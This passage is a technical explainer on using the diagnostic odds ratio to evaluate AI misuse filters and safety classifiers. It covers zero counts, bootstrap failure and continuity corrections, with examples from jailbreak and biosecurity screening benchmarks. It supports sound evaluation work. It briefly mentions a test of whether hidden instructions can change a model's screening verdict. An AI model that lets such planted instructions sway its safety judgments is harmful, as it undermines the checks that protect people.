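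Pollanen calculated a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a widely used risk score, from data on defendants in one Florida county. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those later arrested for a violent offense and 9.2% of the others. Precision was 47% in that dataset, where the base rate was 17.3%, but would be about 12% at a base rate of 3%. He also shows that recalibrating the scores to match observed frequencies better cannot raise the ratio if the scores stay in the same order. Every old threshold then has a new one that flags exactly the same people. For the same reason, recalibration cannot raise a misuse filter's DOR.

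For any filter better than chance, the DOR is higher than the positive likelihood ratio, because it equals that ratio divided by a negative likelihood ratio below 1. At a given base rate, the DOR therefore sets an upper limit on precision but doesn't guarantee that the filter reaches it. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter with a DOR of 112 cannot have a precision above 1.1% at any threshold with that DOR. The broad filter's DOR of 9,801 would allow a precision of almost 50%, but its positive likelihood ratio is only 99, so its actual precision is 1%.

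The requirements become severe when harmful requests are rare. These are the figures for a filter that must catch 95% of harmful requests and be right in half of its flags:

| Base rate | Positive likelihood ratio needed | Highest acceptable false alarm rate | DOR at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10.6% | 161 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.96% | 1,961 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.095% | 19,961 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 0.0095% | 199,961 |

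Even a DOR of 200,000 is enough for the last row only with the right balance between missed harmful requests and flagged benign ones. A filter with that DOR and equal error rates would miss 0.2% of harmful requests and flag 0.2% of benign ones, and its precision would be about 4%.

The likelihood ratio alone is not enough to base a decision on either. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) points out that it ignores whether one error is more serious than the other. The narrow filter has an excellent likelihood ratio of 5,000, but it lets through half of the harmful requests.

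### Detection rate at a fixed false alarm rate

To avoid the trade-off between the two errors, many evaluators set every filter's threshold so that it flags the same share of benign items, then compare detection rates. Tehabsim and colleagues used false alarm rates of 5%, for comparison with earlier work, and 1%, as a stricter standard closer to real use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports detection at 1%, 5% and 10%, because benign prompts dominate real traffic.

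Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, call such a limit a "policy cap". They studied detectors of AI-written text, for which a false alarm can mean accusing a student of cheating. In their approach, whoever sets the policy chooses the highest acceptable false alarm rate, and each detector's threshold is adjusted to meet it. With a cap of 0.5%, only the commercial detector Pangram still caught AI-written text reliably, while an open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa became useless. For the two detectors behind Pangram, a general ranking would have been less clear than a comparison under the cap, because GPTZero was better at avoiding false alarms but OriginalityAI had the larger area under the ROC curve.

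When filters are compared at the same false alarm rate, F, the DOR adds nothing to their detection rates. The second factor in its formula, (1 − F) / F, is the same for every filter, so the filter with the highest detection rate also has the highest DOR.

With this method, which filter looks better can depend on the false alarm rate that the evaluator picks. In the threshold example, the filter's scores for harmful requests average three standard deviations above those for benign ones. A second filter might have harmful scores that average 3.5 standard deviations above the benign ones but vary twice as much. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the first filter detects 75% of harmful requests and the second detects 72%. At 0.1%, the first detects 46% and the second 58%. *Robust performance metrics* notes that ROC curves usually cross in this way. It recommends starting from the full curve, then adding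 plots of detection rate against precision for the base rates that an operator might face.

The usual false alarm rates are also too high for rare harms. Even a filter that catches every harmful request has a likelihood ratio of only 1 / F, where F is the false alarm rate. If F is 1%, the ratio is 100, and if one request in 10,000 is harmful, only about 1% of the flags are correct. For half of the flags to be correct, F must be about 0.01% or less, and measuring a rate that low takes a very large number of benign requests. A threshold that meets the false alarm limit on the test set may also exceed it on real traffic, as Tehabsim and colleagues found.

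Finally, the evaluator needs the filter's scores. Many published results give only one operating point, and some filters output only yes or no. For example, Mayoral-Vilches also had his model judge each WildJailbreak request by generating an answer. The model caught 96.6% of the harmful requests and flagged 14.3% of the benign ones. This judge had no threshold to adjust, so nobody could set its false alarm rate to 6.7% to compare it with the classifier at its higher threshold.

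### When a single number is still useful

The DOR is most useful for comparing results like these, which come from different thresholds that can't be aligned. The generating judge has a DOR of 168, against 112 for the classifier at its higher threshold, which suggests that the judge separates the two groups better. Results at the classifier's lower threshold support this. The classifier caught 95.5% of misuse at that threshold, with a false alarm rate of 16.2%. The judge missed less misuse and raised fewer false alarms, although the difference in false alarms was small (30 against 34).

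Researchers who pool many medical studies face the same problem, since each study may have used its own threshold. Glas and colleagues describe a method in which researchers plot the logarithm of each study's DOR against a measure of its threshold, usually the log odds of a detection plus the log odds of a false alarm, and fit a straight line. If the slope is zero, the DOR does not change with the threshold, so one DOR can stand for all the studies. The height of the line where the threshold measure is zero gives the logarithm of the DOR at the balanced threshold.

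For the two magnetic resonance techniques that Glas and colleagues reanalyzed, this method gave DORs of 62 and 376, with slopes of 0.41 and −0.37. Glas and colleagues cautioned against comparing the two DORs directly because the slopes were not zero. The line through the two WildJailbreak thresholds has a slope of about −0.01, but two nearby points are weak evidence that the DOR would stay constant at other thresholds.

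With only one operating point per filter, a reader cannot estimate a slope but can check whether thresholds alone could explain a difference in DOR. In the example with two normal distributions, moving from the balanced threshold to a false alarm rate of 0.1% multiplied the DOR by 4.4, and moving to 0.01% multiplied it by 16. So if one filter operates near its balanced threshold and another at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a DOR four times higher for the second filter is no evidence that it better distinguishes harmful requests from benign ones.

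## What happens when a filter makes no misses or no false alarms?

The DOR formula divides by the number of misses times the number of false alarms, so it has no finite value when either count is zero. The DOR is then infinite if the filter caught at least one harmful item and passed at least one benign one. Otherwise the numerator is also zero, and the DOR is undefined.

### Infinite and undefined results

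These are results that a filter could have on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts or, in the last row, on 1,000 harmful prompts alone:

| Result | Misses (FN) | False alarms (FP) | TP × TN | FP × FN | DOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses | 0 | 20 | 980,000 | 0 | infinite |
| No false alarms | 50 | 0 | 950,000 | 0 | infinite |
| No errors | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | infinite |
| Flags everything | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
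| Flags nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Only harmful prompts in the set | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

An infinite DOR ranks above every finite one, because the DOR grows without limit as errors of one kind become rarer. An undefined DOR cannot be ranked. For example, if a filter flags all 2,000 prompts, its DOR is undefined. Changing its decision on one benign prompt makes the DOR infinite, changing its decision on one harmful prompt makes it 0, and changing both makes it exactly 1.

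Chicco and colleagues argue that an infinite DOR is meaningful only when the filter makes no errors at all. If only one of the two error counts is zero, the DOR is infinite no matter how many errors of the other kind the filter makes. Their rescaled DOR, TP × TN / (TP × TN + FP × FN), avoids the division by zero but equals 1 in all three rows where the DOR is infinite.

Software can give the same output for infinite and undefined results. In the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the function for likelihood ratios returns "not a number" after any division by zero, so a filter with no false alarms gets the same positive likelihood ratio as one that flags nothing. scikit-learn's *Class Likelihood Ratios to measure classification performance* cautions users not to interpret the result for a filter that flags nothing as infinite. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.class likelihood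 ratios*, users can choose a replacement value, including infinity, but it applies to every division by zero. Replacing these results with zero would be worse, because a perfect filter would get a DOR of 0, the lowest possible. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) avoids this convention because it can reward a classifier for producing undefined results.

A test set with only one class gives no DOR, whatever the filter does. On a test set with both classes, a filter that flags everything has two known rates, both 100%, which show that it is worthless. On a set of harmful prompts alone, such as the HarmBench prompts, the false alarm rate is unknown, and adding more harmful prompts would not help. Similarly, a set of benign items alone gives no detection rate. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes a rule-based screen for AI-generated plans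 to edit genomes. The screen refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, but the set contained no hazardous plans, so its detection rate and DOR cannot be calculated from this test.

The DOR lacks a finite value for far more of the possible tables than a single rate does. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that a rate such as the false alarm rate is undefined for n + 1 of the possible tables with n items. The DOR is infinite or undefined for (n + 1)² of them. With 100 items, there are 176,851 possible tables, of which 101 leave the false alarm rate undefined and 10,201 leave the DOR infinite or undefined.

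### The standard error

The formula for the standard error of the log DOR adds the reciprocals of the four counts, so a zero in any cell makes the result infinite. An evaluator therefore can't calculate a confidence interval for an infinite DOR. *Hypothesis testing and sample size considerations for the test-negative design*, a paper about a method for estimating how well vaccines work, calls the corresponding test statistic "intractable" when a cell is zero.

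The formula becomes unreliable even before a count reaches zero. *A two-step log-linear procedure for graphical representation and inference of associations* (2026) notes that the formula comes from the delta method, which treats the logarithm as a straight line near the observed counts. This works well for 20 false alarms, where one fewer would raise the log DOR by 0.051 and the straight line gives 0.050. Going from two false alarms to one raises the log DOR by about 0.69, while the straight line gives 0.50, and going from one to zero makes it infinite.

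The usual standard error for a single rate fails in the opposite way. For a false alarm rate F measured on N benign prompts, it is √(F(1 − F) / N), which is zero when F is zero. So when there are no false alarms, the false alarm rate looks exactly known while the DOR looks completely uncertain.

### Why strong filters are affected most

If a filter misses each harmful prompt with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none of H harmful prompts is

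P(no misses) = (1 − m)^H

For a miss rate of 0.1% and 500 harmful prompts, this is 0.999^500, or about 61%.

| True miss rate | 100 harmful prompts | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |

The same formula gives the chance of no false alarms, and the DOR is infinite if either count is zero. If a filter's miss rate and false alarm rate are both 0.1%, a test on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts will give an infinite DOR about 85% of the time. If both rates are 1%, this will happen only about 1% of the time.

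An evaluator who drops results without a finite DOR therefore tends to remove the best filters from the comparison. In Hu's test on about 200 XSTest prompts, OLMo was the only one of three language models with a finite DOR, because the other two missed no harmful prompts. Dropping infinite results would have left only the model that let harmful prompts through. Similarly, if an evaluator averages one filter's DORs over several test sets but leaves out the sets with no misses or no false alarms, the average will cover mostly the filter's worse results.

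Zero counts can affect a large share of results. *The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools for Variant Curation* evaluates software that predicts whether genetic variants cause disease. The software raised no false alarms in 37% of its tests, so dropping those without a finite DOR would discard more than a third of the tests.

A published error rate of zero may have been rounded down from a small nonzero rate. For example, a filter with four false alarms among 10,000 benign prompts has a false alarm rate of 0.04%, which rounds to 0.0%. A reader who calculates the DOR from the rounded rate will wrongly get infinity.

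Zero counts are also more likely, and less informative, when test items resemble each other. The BioFirewall test included 288 legitimate plans, 280 of which differed only in the name of the gene. A screen that accepts one of these 280 will probably accept the rest. Ali and colleagues calculate that the true refusal rate could be as high as 1.03% if all 288 plans are treated as independent, but as high as 63.2% if only the three templates behind them are.

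### The largest finite value

The highest finite DOR comes from exactly one miss and one false alarm. For H harmful and B benign items, Lovell and colleagues give it as

largest finite DOR = (H − 1) × (B − 1)

With 500 prompts of each kind, the largest finite DOR the test can give is 499 × 499 = 249,001, from one miss and one false alarm. A filter with miss and false-alarm rates of 0.1% has a true DOR of 998,001, so the test would give either an infinite DOR or one less than a quarter of the true value.

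The limit differs greatly between public test sets:

| Test set | Harmful items | Benign items | Largest finite DOR (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 233 | 126 | 29,000 |
| XSTest | 200 | 250 | 50,000 |
| WildGuardTest | 282 | 1,407 | 395,000 |
| ToxicChat, test split | 362 | 2,491 | 899,000 |
| BeaverTails, test split | 1,734 | 1,287 | 2,200,000 |

A filter that made one error of each kind on every set would have a DOR about 77 times as high on BeaverTails as on AegisSafetyTest. Part of that difference is justified, since one miss among 1,734 harmful items is a better result than one among 233. But if the filter's true error rates were low enough, the size of the set would explain nearly all of the difference.

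The base rate cancels out of the DOR formula, but it still affects the largest finite DOR a test set can produce, which occurs with one miss and one false alarm. With 2,000 prompts, that maximum is 999 × 999, or 998,001, if half are harmful, and 19 × 1,979, or 37,601, if only 1% are.

The possible DOR values are also far apart near the top. On AegisSafetyTest, a second false alarm would cut the DOR from 29,000 to about 14,400, and a third would cut it to about 9,500. The DOR can't fall between these values unless the number of misses changes, so a single prompt can make one filter look twice as good as another.

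Lovell and colleagues draw the log DOR on a fixed scale by dividing it by the logarithm of the largest finite DOR possible for the test set. This does not make results from sets of different sizes comparable. A DOR of 931 is 0.49 on this scale for a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, but 0.74 for a set of 100 of each.

### Five language models and 200 protein sequences

The BioFirewall study shows that a very weak filter can have an infinite DOR. Ali and colleagues asked five language models to screen 200 protein sequences, half of them benign and half known toxins that stood in for more dangerous agents. A model could allow, flag or refuse each sequence, and the researchers counted both flags and refusals as hazard calls. They left out sequences for which a model declined to give a verdict or the record had no usable answer.

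| Model | Toxins caught | False alarms | Sequences left out | DOR | DOR with one more false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 0 of 63 | 94 | infinite | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 29 | 0 of 82 | 89 | infinite | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 54 of 69 | 12 of 66 | 65 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-next-80b | 2 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 | infinite | 2.0 |

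Qwen caught only 2 of 100 toxins, but its DOR is infinite because it raised no false alarms. DeepSeek caught 54 of 69 toxins and has a DOR of only 16. One false alarm would have lowered Qwen's DOR from infinity to 2. Qwen's result is also weak evidence that it can recognize toxins, because a model that flagged two of the 200 sequences at random would pick two toxins about a quarter of the time and also get an infinite DOR. Filters with no false alarms had the same advantage on lam% in the TREC spam track.

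Other measures rank Qwen and DeepSeek more sensibly. The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0.10 for Qwen and 0.60 for DeepSeek. The negative likelihood ratio, which also stays finite when there are no false alarms, is 0.98 for Qwen and 0.27 for DeepSeek. When Qwen doesn't flag a sequence, the odds that the sequence is a toxin hardly fall.

Two of the infinite values depend on which answers the researchers left out. Opus declined to judge 71 toxins and 18 benign sequences, and Sonnet declined 57 and 37. If an application blocked anything the model declined to judge, these would count as hazard calls, giving Opus a DOR of 21 and Sonnet a DOR of 2.5. DeepSeek has no recorded answer for 31 toxins and 34 benign sequences, mostly for unknown reasons. Counting those sequences as allowed would lower its DOR to 8.6.

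A filter that sometimes raises false alarms can easily raise none in a small test. Ali and colleagues also ran the three Claude models on 844 sequences, including the original 200. Opus caught 32 of the 114 toxins it judged and raised 5 false alarms on 338 benign sequences, for a DOR of 26. At that false alarm rate, Opus would have had about a 30% chance of raising none on the 82 benign sequences it judged in the smaller test.

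On the larger set, Haiku allowed all 482 toxins and refused one of the 362 benign sequences, for a DOR of 0. It refused that sequence because it wrongly identified two letters in it as invalid. If an evaluator discounts this refusal because it had nothing to do with danger, Haiku flagged nothing and its DOR is undefined. The researchers had results for a fourth model on 259 of the 844 sequences, but left it out because all 259 were toxins, so it had no false alarm rate.

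### Why resampling cannot reveal unseen errors

Evaluators often use the bootstrap when a standard formula for a confidence interval fails. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the values form the interval.

Resampling does not work if the filter made no errors. Qwen judged all 100 benign sequences correctly, so every resample also contains 100 correct decisions. Using 500 resamples, Ali and colleagues report an interval of 0.000 to 0.000 for Qwen's false alarm rate. Opus and Sonnet have the same interval, although they judged only 82 and 63 benign sequences. Haiku, with one false alarm in 100, has an interval of 0.000 to 0.030. The interval is therefore wider with one observed error than with none, even though no model's false alarm rate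 is known exactly.

Ali and colleagues used a different method for a subgroup of decisions that were all correct, because a bootstrap interval of zero width could be mistaken for evidence about future errors. They also calculated that a model with no false alarms on 100 benign sequences could still have a true false alarm rate of up to 2.95%. In a separate test of whether hidden instructions could change a model's verdict, DeepSeek gave no usable verdicts, yet their scoring code recorded a rate of zero with an interval of zero width. They treat this result as missing.

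Another of their experiments shows that errors can appear when the test items change. BioFirewall includes a monitor for attacks that split a hazardous plan over several requests. In a test with DNA fragments, it caught all 60 attacks and raised no false alarms on 60 randomly generated benign sessions. When the researchers repeated the test with 20 random seeds, 12 of the runs produced one false alarm each. Resampling the original 60 benign sessions could not have revealed these errors, because none of those sessions had triggered a false alarm.

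A bootstrap of the DOR itself can fail even when both error counts are above zero. If a filter made one false alarm, about 37% of the new samples will not include it, and their DOR will be infinite. With three false alarms, about 5% of the samples will still have an infinite DOR. Since a 95% interval cuts off only the top 2.5% of values, its upper end is infinite whenever a filter made three or fewer errors of either kind. TWGuard, with eight misses and one false alarm, would have no finite upper limit. Discarding the samples with an infinite DOR would make the interval finite, but it would also remove the results most favorable to the filter.

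*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that bootstrap intervals perform poorly in small evaluations of language models. It also advises against intervals based on the central limit theorem, including the usual one for a single rate. Simulating new samples from a fitted statistical model has the same weakness as the bootstrap if the model uses the observed error rate. Lovell and colleagues show this with a classifier of cocaine purity that made no misses on 26 positive samples. A simple binomial model fitted to that result gives a 100% probability that the classifier will catch every future positive sample. Under a model that also allows for uncertainty about the true detection rate, anything from about 80% to 100% is plausible.

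*The Performance of In Silico Prediction Tools* avoids this by drawing samples from an assumed error rate above zero. For a test with no false alarms, it uses the false alarm rate that would produce no false alarms half the time, which is about 0.7% with 100 benign items. The simulated tests then include some false alarms, but their number depends on the choice of one half and on the number of items, because the observed results contain no false alarms from which to estimate a rate.

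## Can a correction restore the measure?

A correction can only partly restore the measure. It can replace an infinite DOR with a finite one, but the new value depends heavily on the correction chosen and the size of the test set. The data do support a lower limit for the DOR, which exact methods can calculate without any correction.

### Adding one half to every count

The usual repair adds 0.5 to each of the four counts:

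corrected DOR = [(TP + 0.5) × (TN + 0.5)] / [(FP + 0.5) × (FN + 0.5)]

The standard error uses the same corrected counts. For the example filter, with 50 misses and 20 false alarms on 2,000 prompts, the correction lowers the DOR from 931 to 900. With 50 misses and no false alarms, the corrected DOR would be about 37,700 instead of infinity.

Agresti (1999), in *On Logit Confidence Intervals for the Odds Ratio with Small Samples*, credits the correction to two papers from 1956, by J. B. S. Haldane and F. J. Anscombe. It reduces a bias in the log odds ratio that also affects tables without zeros. Suppose a filter misses each of n harmful prompts with probability m, and an evaluator adds a constant c to both the misses and the detections. Because the logarithm is a curve that flattens out, the average of the logarithm of a varying count is below the logarithm of the average count. For the misses,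 the gap is about (1 − m) / (2nm), and adding c makes up c / (nm) of it. The same reasoning applies to the detections. Subtracting one logarithm from the other gives

average log odds ≈ log[(1 − m) / m] + (1 − 2m) × (½ − c) / [n × m × (1 − m)]

The last term is the bias, and it is zero for every miss rate if c is one half. Without a correction, the example filter's log DOR would be too high by about 0.01 because of the misses and 0.02 because of the false alarms, which would make the DOR about 3% too high. The correction lowers it by almost exactly that amount.

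This approximation works only when the test is expected to produce a reasonable number of errors, and strong filters make too few. Take a filter whose miss rate and false alarm rate are both 0.1%, tested on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts. On average, the test will produce 0.5 misses and 0.5 false alarms. The filter's true DOR is 998,001, but the geometric mean of its corrected DOR over repeated tests is only about 380,000. If both rates were 0.01%, the true DOR would be about 100 million, but the corrected DOR could not exceed 1,002,001, its value for a test without errors.

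### Every table, or only those with zeros?

Some evaluators add 0.5 only when a count is zero. Walter (1985), in *Small sample estimation of log odds ratios from logistic regression*, compared this rule with correcting every table, using all possible tables for various small sample sizes. Correcting every table usually gave lower bias and lower mean squared error, so he advised against correcting only when a count is zero. He allowed for exceptions when a researcher already has good estimates of the two probabilities.

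*MorphoHELM* (2026), a benchmark for software that analyzes microscope images of cells, takes the opposite view and adds 0.5 only to tables with a zero. It leaves other tables alone because, in small tables, the constant would move the expected odds ratio away from 1 when there is no real association. Its odds ratios measure how strongly a search for similar images favors compounds that act on cells in the same way, and it reports their geometric mean. An earlier study had instead replaced infinite odds ratios with a fixed large number, the size of the whole background set. On one task, this gave a mean odds ratio of 32.1 even though 83% of the individual odds ratios were zero. But an odds ratio of zero also requires a zero count, so at least 83% of the tables on that task get the 0.5 correction whether it applies to every table or only to those with a zero.

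For a ranking of filters, correcting only some of the tables causes a problem. These are results on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts:

| Misses | False alarms | Uncorrected DOR | Corrected only if a count is zero | Always corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | infinite | 1,333,000 | 1,333,000 |
| 2 | 0 | infinite | 799,000 | 799,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 998,001 | 998,001 | 444,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 498,501 | 498,501 | 266,000 |

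Under the selective rule, the filter with two misses and no false alarms ranks below the filter with one of each, although the first filter's uncorrected DOR is infinite. For a filter with one miss, the first false alarm lowers the DOR by only a quarter, while the second halves it. Neither happens if the evaluator corrects every table.

### A perfect result measures the test set

For a filter that makes no errors on H harmful and B benign items, the corrected odds of a flag are (H + 0.5) / 0.5 among harmful items, or 2H + 1. The corrected odds of a pass among benign items are 2B + 1. Therefore

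corrected DOR with no errors = (2H + 1) × (2B + 1)

When a filter makes no errors, the corrected DOR depends only on the numbers of harmful and benign prompts. With 1,000 prompts of each kind, it is 2,001 × 2,001, or about 4.0 million. With 20 harmful and 1,980 benign prompts, it is 41 × 3,961, or about 162,000. The total number of prompts and the perfect result are the same in both cases, but the values differ by a factor of about 25 because the base rates differ. The corrected DOR has therefore lost the measure's main attraction, which was that it did not depend on the base rate. On the public test sets discussed earlier, a perfect filter would get about 118,000 on AegisSafetyTest and 8.9 million on BeaverTails.

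The size of the constant matters just as much. StatsDirect's *Meta-analysis Options*, a help page for a statistics program, explains that users can choose the constant and notes that Agresti has recommended smaller ones. If an evaluator added 0.1 instead of 0.5, the odds ratio for the perfect result on the balanced set would rise from 4.0 million to 100 million.

The correction can also make a useless filter look informative. Suppose a filter flags everything in a set of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign prompts, the sizes of the WildJailbreak set. Its DOR is undefined, but the corrected value is

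(2,000.5 × 0.5) / (210.5 × 0.5) = 9.5

A filter that flags nothing would get a corrected odds ratio of 0.105, which wrongly suggests that it is worse than chance. Both results come from adding the same 0.5 to the counts of two classes of very different sizes. The 95% interval for the filter that flags everything runs from 0.19 to 480, which includes 1, the value for a worthless filter. Readers would not see this in a ranking that showed only the estimates.

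With 1,000 prompts of each kind, even the interval's upper limit cannot exceed about 200 million, the value for a perfect result. A filter with a miss rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 each has a DOR of about 10 billion, so no result on this test set could produce an interval that contains the true value.

Agresti measured this weakness for small samples. He drew 10,000 random pairs of probabilities, with 10 observations per group, and calculated how often each 95% interval would contain the true odds ratio. The interval based on the 0.5 correction contained it 95.6% of the time on average. It worked well up to odds ratios of about 11, but it failed badly for some odds ratios above about 55, and it never contained the most extreme ones. He considered it adequate if odds ratios are below about five and the groups are not very unequal in size. A strong filter has a far higher DOR,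 and many safety test sets have groups of very unequal size.

### Corrections that follow the size of each class

A correction can account for unequal classes by adding more to the counts of the larger class. Sweeting, Sutton and Lambert (2004), in *What to add to nothing?*, studied such corrections for medical trials in which the treated and untreated groups differ in size. For a filter tested on H harmful and B benign items, with N = H + B, the correction adds H / N to both counts for harmful items and B / N to both counts for benign items. The two constants sum to 1, and each equals one half if the classes are the same size.

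A perfect filter's odds of a flag among harmful items are then

(H + H / N) / (H / N) = N + 1

The odds of a pass among benign items are also N + 1, so the corrected DOR is (N + 1)² at any base rate, or about 4.0 million with 2,000 prompts. For a filter that flags everything, the odds of a flag are N + 1 in both classes, so the DOR is 1, as it should be.

The drawback is that a small class gets very little correction. If only 20 of the 2,000 prompts are harmful, the constant for that class is 0.01, and the filter's estimated miss rate is 0.01 / 20.02, or about 1 in 2,000. Yet a filter that misses 3% of harmful prompts would catch all 20 more than half the time. The standard error does show how imprecise the estimate is, because the 0.01 misses add 100 to the sum under the square root. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.01 to more than a quadrillion.

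Sweeting and colleagues simulated pooling several trials with rare events. The proportional correction and a correction based on the pooled odds ratio of the other trials both did better than a constant 0.5 in nearly all situations. Pooling the trials by weighting each log odds ratio by the inverse of its variance worked badly with every correction, while logistic regression was nearly unbiased. These results apply only loosely to filters. A rare side effect is uncommon in both groups of a trial, so the zeros tend to occur in the same row of the table, whereas a strong filter flags nearly all of one class and almost none of the other, so its zeros are in diagonally opposite cells.

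Agresti proposed a different way of spreading the correction. It adds to each cell

2 × (row total × column total) / N²

These additions follow the pattern the table would show if flags were unrelated to harm. When there are no misses or no false alarms, he also set the interval's upper limit to infinity, because such data are consistent with an indefinitely large odds ratio. He recommended this method over the 0.5 correction, and its intervals performed much better for large odds ratios. However, the estimate for a perfect filter still depends on the base rate, in the opposite direction from the 0.5 correction.

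| Correction | No errors, 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign | No errors, 20 harmful and 1,980 benign | Flags all of 2,000 harmful and 210 benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every cell | 4.0 million | 162,000 | 9.5 |
| Proportional to class size | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 1 |
| Agresti's method | 4.0 million | 101 million | undefined |

All three corrections add a total of 2 to the table and differ only in how they divide it among the cells. The estimate in the middle column still ranges from 162,000 to 101 million.

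### Priors on the two error rates

A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown rate, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. A beta distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. For the detection rate, a Beta(a, b) prior has the same effect as earlier detections (a) and misses (b). A test with TP detections and FN misses updates it to Beta(TP + a, FN + b). The false alarm rate is updated in the same way. Lovell and colleagues use this approach to show how much uncertainty a test leaves in measures such as the Matthews correlation coefficient.

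When a and b are both one half, the updated averages of the two rates give exactly the DOR with the 0.5 correction. Using the correction therefore amounts to assuming, before the test, that each of the filter's rates follows a Beta(½, ½) distribution, which puts most of its weight near 0% and 100%. An evaluator who finds this assumption unreasonable can choose another prior, such as one based on the filter's results on similar test sets.

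The main advantage over a simple correction is that the interval doesn't depend on the log DOR being normally distributed, an assumption that is badly wrong when a count is zero. The interval is the middle 95% of the DORs calculated from many pairs of rates drawn from the two updated distributions. But with so few errors, the prior strongly influences the upper limit.

### Firth's penalized regression

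Logistic regression can estimate a DOR while adjusting for other variables, such as the language of a prompt or the type of attack. In its simplest form, the model is

log odds of a flag = α + β × (1 if harmful, 0 if benign)

and β is the log DOR. If the filter made no false alarms, the fit keeps improving as β grows, so the software never finds a finite answer.

David Firth's method multiplies the likelihood, the probability of the observed results under the model, by a penalty that prevents this. For a two-by-two table, the likelihood is

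D^TP × (1 − D)^FN × F^FP × (1 − F)^TN

where D is the detection rate and F the false alarm rate. Apart from a constant, the penalty is the square root of D(1 − D)F(1 − F). Multiplying the two adds one half to each exponent, which is the likelihood of a table with 0.5 added to every count. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, point out this equivalence, and *Conjugate priors and bias reduction for logistic regression models* (2022) notes that for a single rate the penalty matches both a Beta(½, ½) prior and Haldane's correction.

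For one table, Firth's method therefore gives the same estimate as the 0.5 correction and depends on the test set in the same way. It becomes useful when an evaluator includes several variables, some of which have categories without errors. It also provides a better interval. Puhr and colleagues prefer the interval containing every value of β whose penalized likelihood is close to the maximum. This interval can extend further on one side of the estimate than on the other, even on the logarithmic scale.

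The penalty distorts predicted probabilities by pulling them toward 50%. In an example from Puhr and colleagues, an outcome occurred in 5 of 100 people without a risk factor and 1 of 5 people with one. Ordinary regression predicts the observed 5% and 20%. Firth's method predicts 5.4% and 25%, which raises the average prediction from 5.7% to 6.4%. It also raises the odds ratio from 4.75 to 5.8, so adding 0.5 does not always move it closer to 1.

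Puhr and colleagues offer two variants, FLIC and FLAC, that bring the average prediction back to the observed share. FLIC re-estimates only the constant α and leaves the odds ratio at 5.8. FLAC treats the penalty as artificial observations and adds a variable that marks them, which lowers the odds ratio to 3.7. A distorted average prediction would matter to an operator who used the regression to predict how likely a flagged request is to be harmful, since harmful requests are rare in real traffic.

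### Exact limits without a correction

An exact conditional interval needs neither a correction nor a prior. It treats the table's row and column totals as fixed and includes the DORs that make the observed number of true positives reasonably likely. StatsDirect's *Confidence Interval for 2 by 2 Odds* describes the calculation. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the DOR at which a count of true positives at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the DOR at which a count at least as low has that probability. If the number of true positives is the highest that the totals allow, both the best estimate and the upper limit are infinite, but the lower limit is finite.

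For a filter with no errors on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts, the lower limit is about 135,000. With 20 harmful and 1,980 benign prompts, it is about 5,100. The limit also depends on the mix, and it should, because a test with only 20 harmful prompts provides much weaker evidence that the filter rarely misses any.

The exact method is conservative. In Agresti's simulations, its 95% interval contained the true odds ratio 98.6% of the time on average and was considerably wider than the intervals from the other methods. A variant called mid-P, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, gives narrower intervals but no longer guarantees 95% coverage.

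### One table, five answers

The language model Claude Opus 4.8, as tested by Ali and colleagues, provides a table with a zero. Among the protein sequences that it judged, it detected 11 toxins, missed 18, raised no false alarms and correctly passed 82 benign sequences. With the 0.5 correction, the DOR is

(11.5 × 82.5) / (0.5 × 18.5) = 103

The standard error is √(1/11.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/18.5 + 1/82.5), or 1.47. The half of a false alarm that the correction supplied accounts for 2.00 of the 2.15 under the square root. Other methods give quite different results for the same table:

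| Method | Estimated DOR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 correction | 103 | 6 to 1,800 |
| Correction proportional to class size | 69 | 6 to 770 |
| Firth's method, likelihood-based interval | 103 | 12 to 13,000 |
| Beta(½, ½) priors | 225 (median) | 17 to 106,000 |
| Exact conditional method | infinite | 10 to infinity |

The upper limits range from 770 to infinity because the table contains almost no information about them. Eighty-two benign sequences would most likely produce no false alarms whether the true false alarm rate were 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Even the choice between two standard priors has a large effect. With Beta(1, 1) priors, which treat every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the median would fall from 225 to about 76 and the upper limit from 106,000 to about 2,200.

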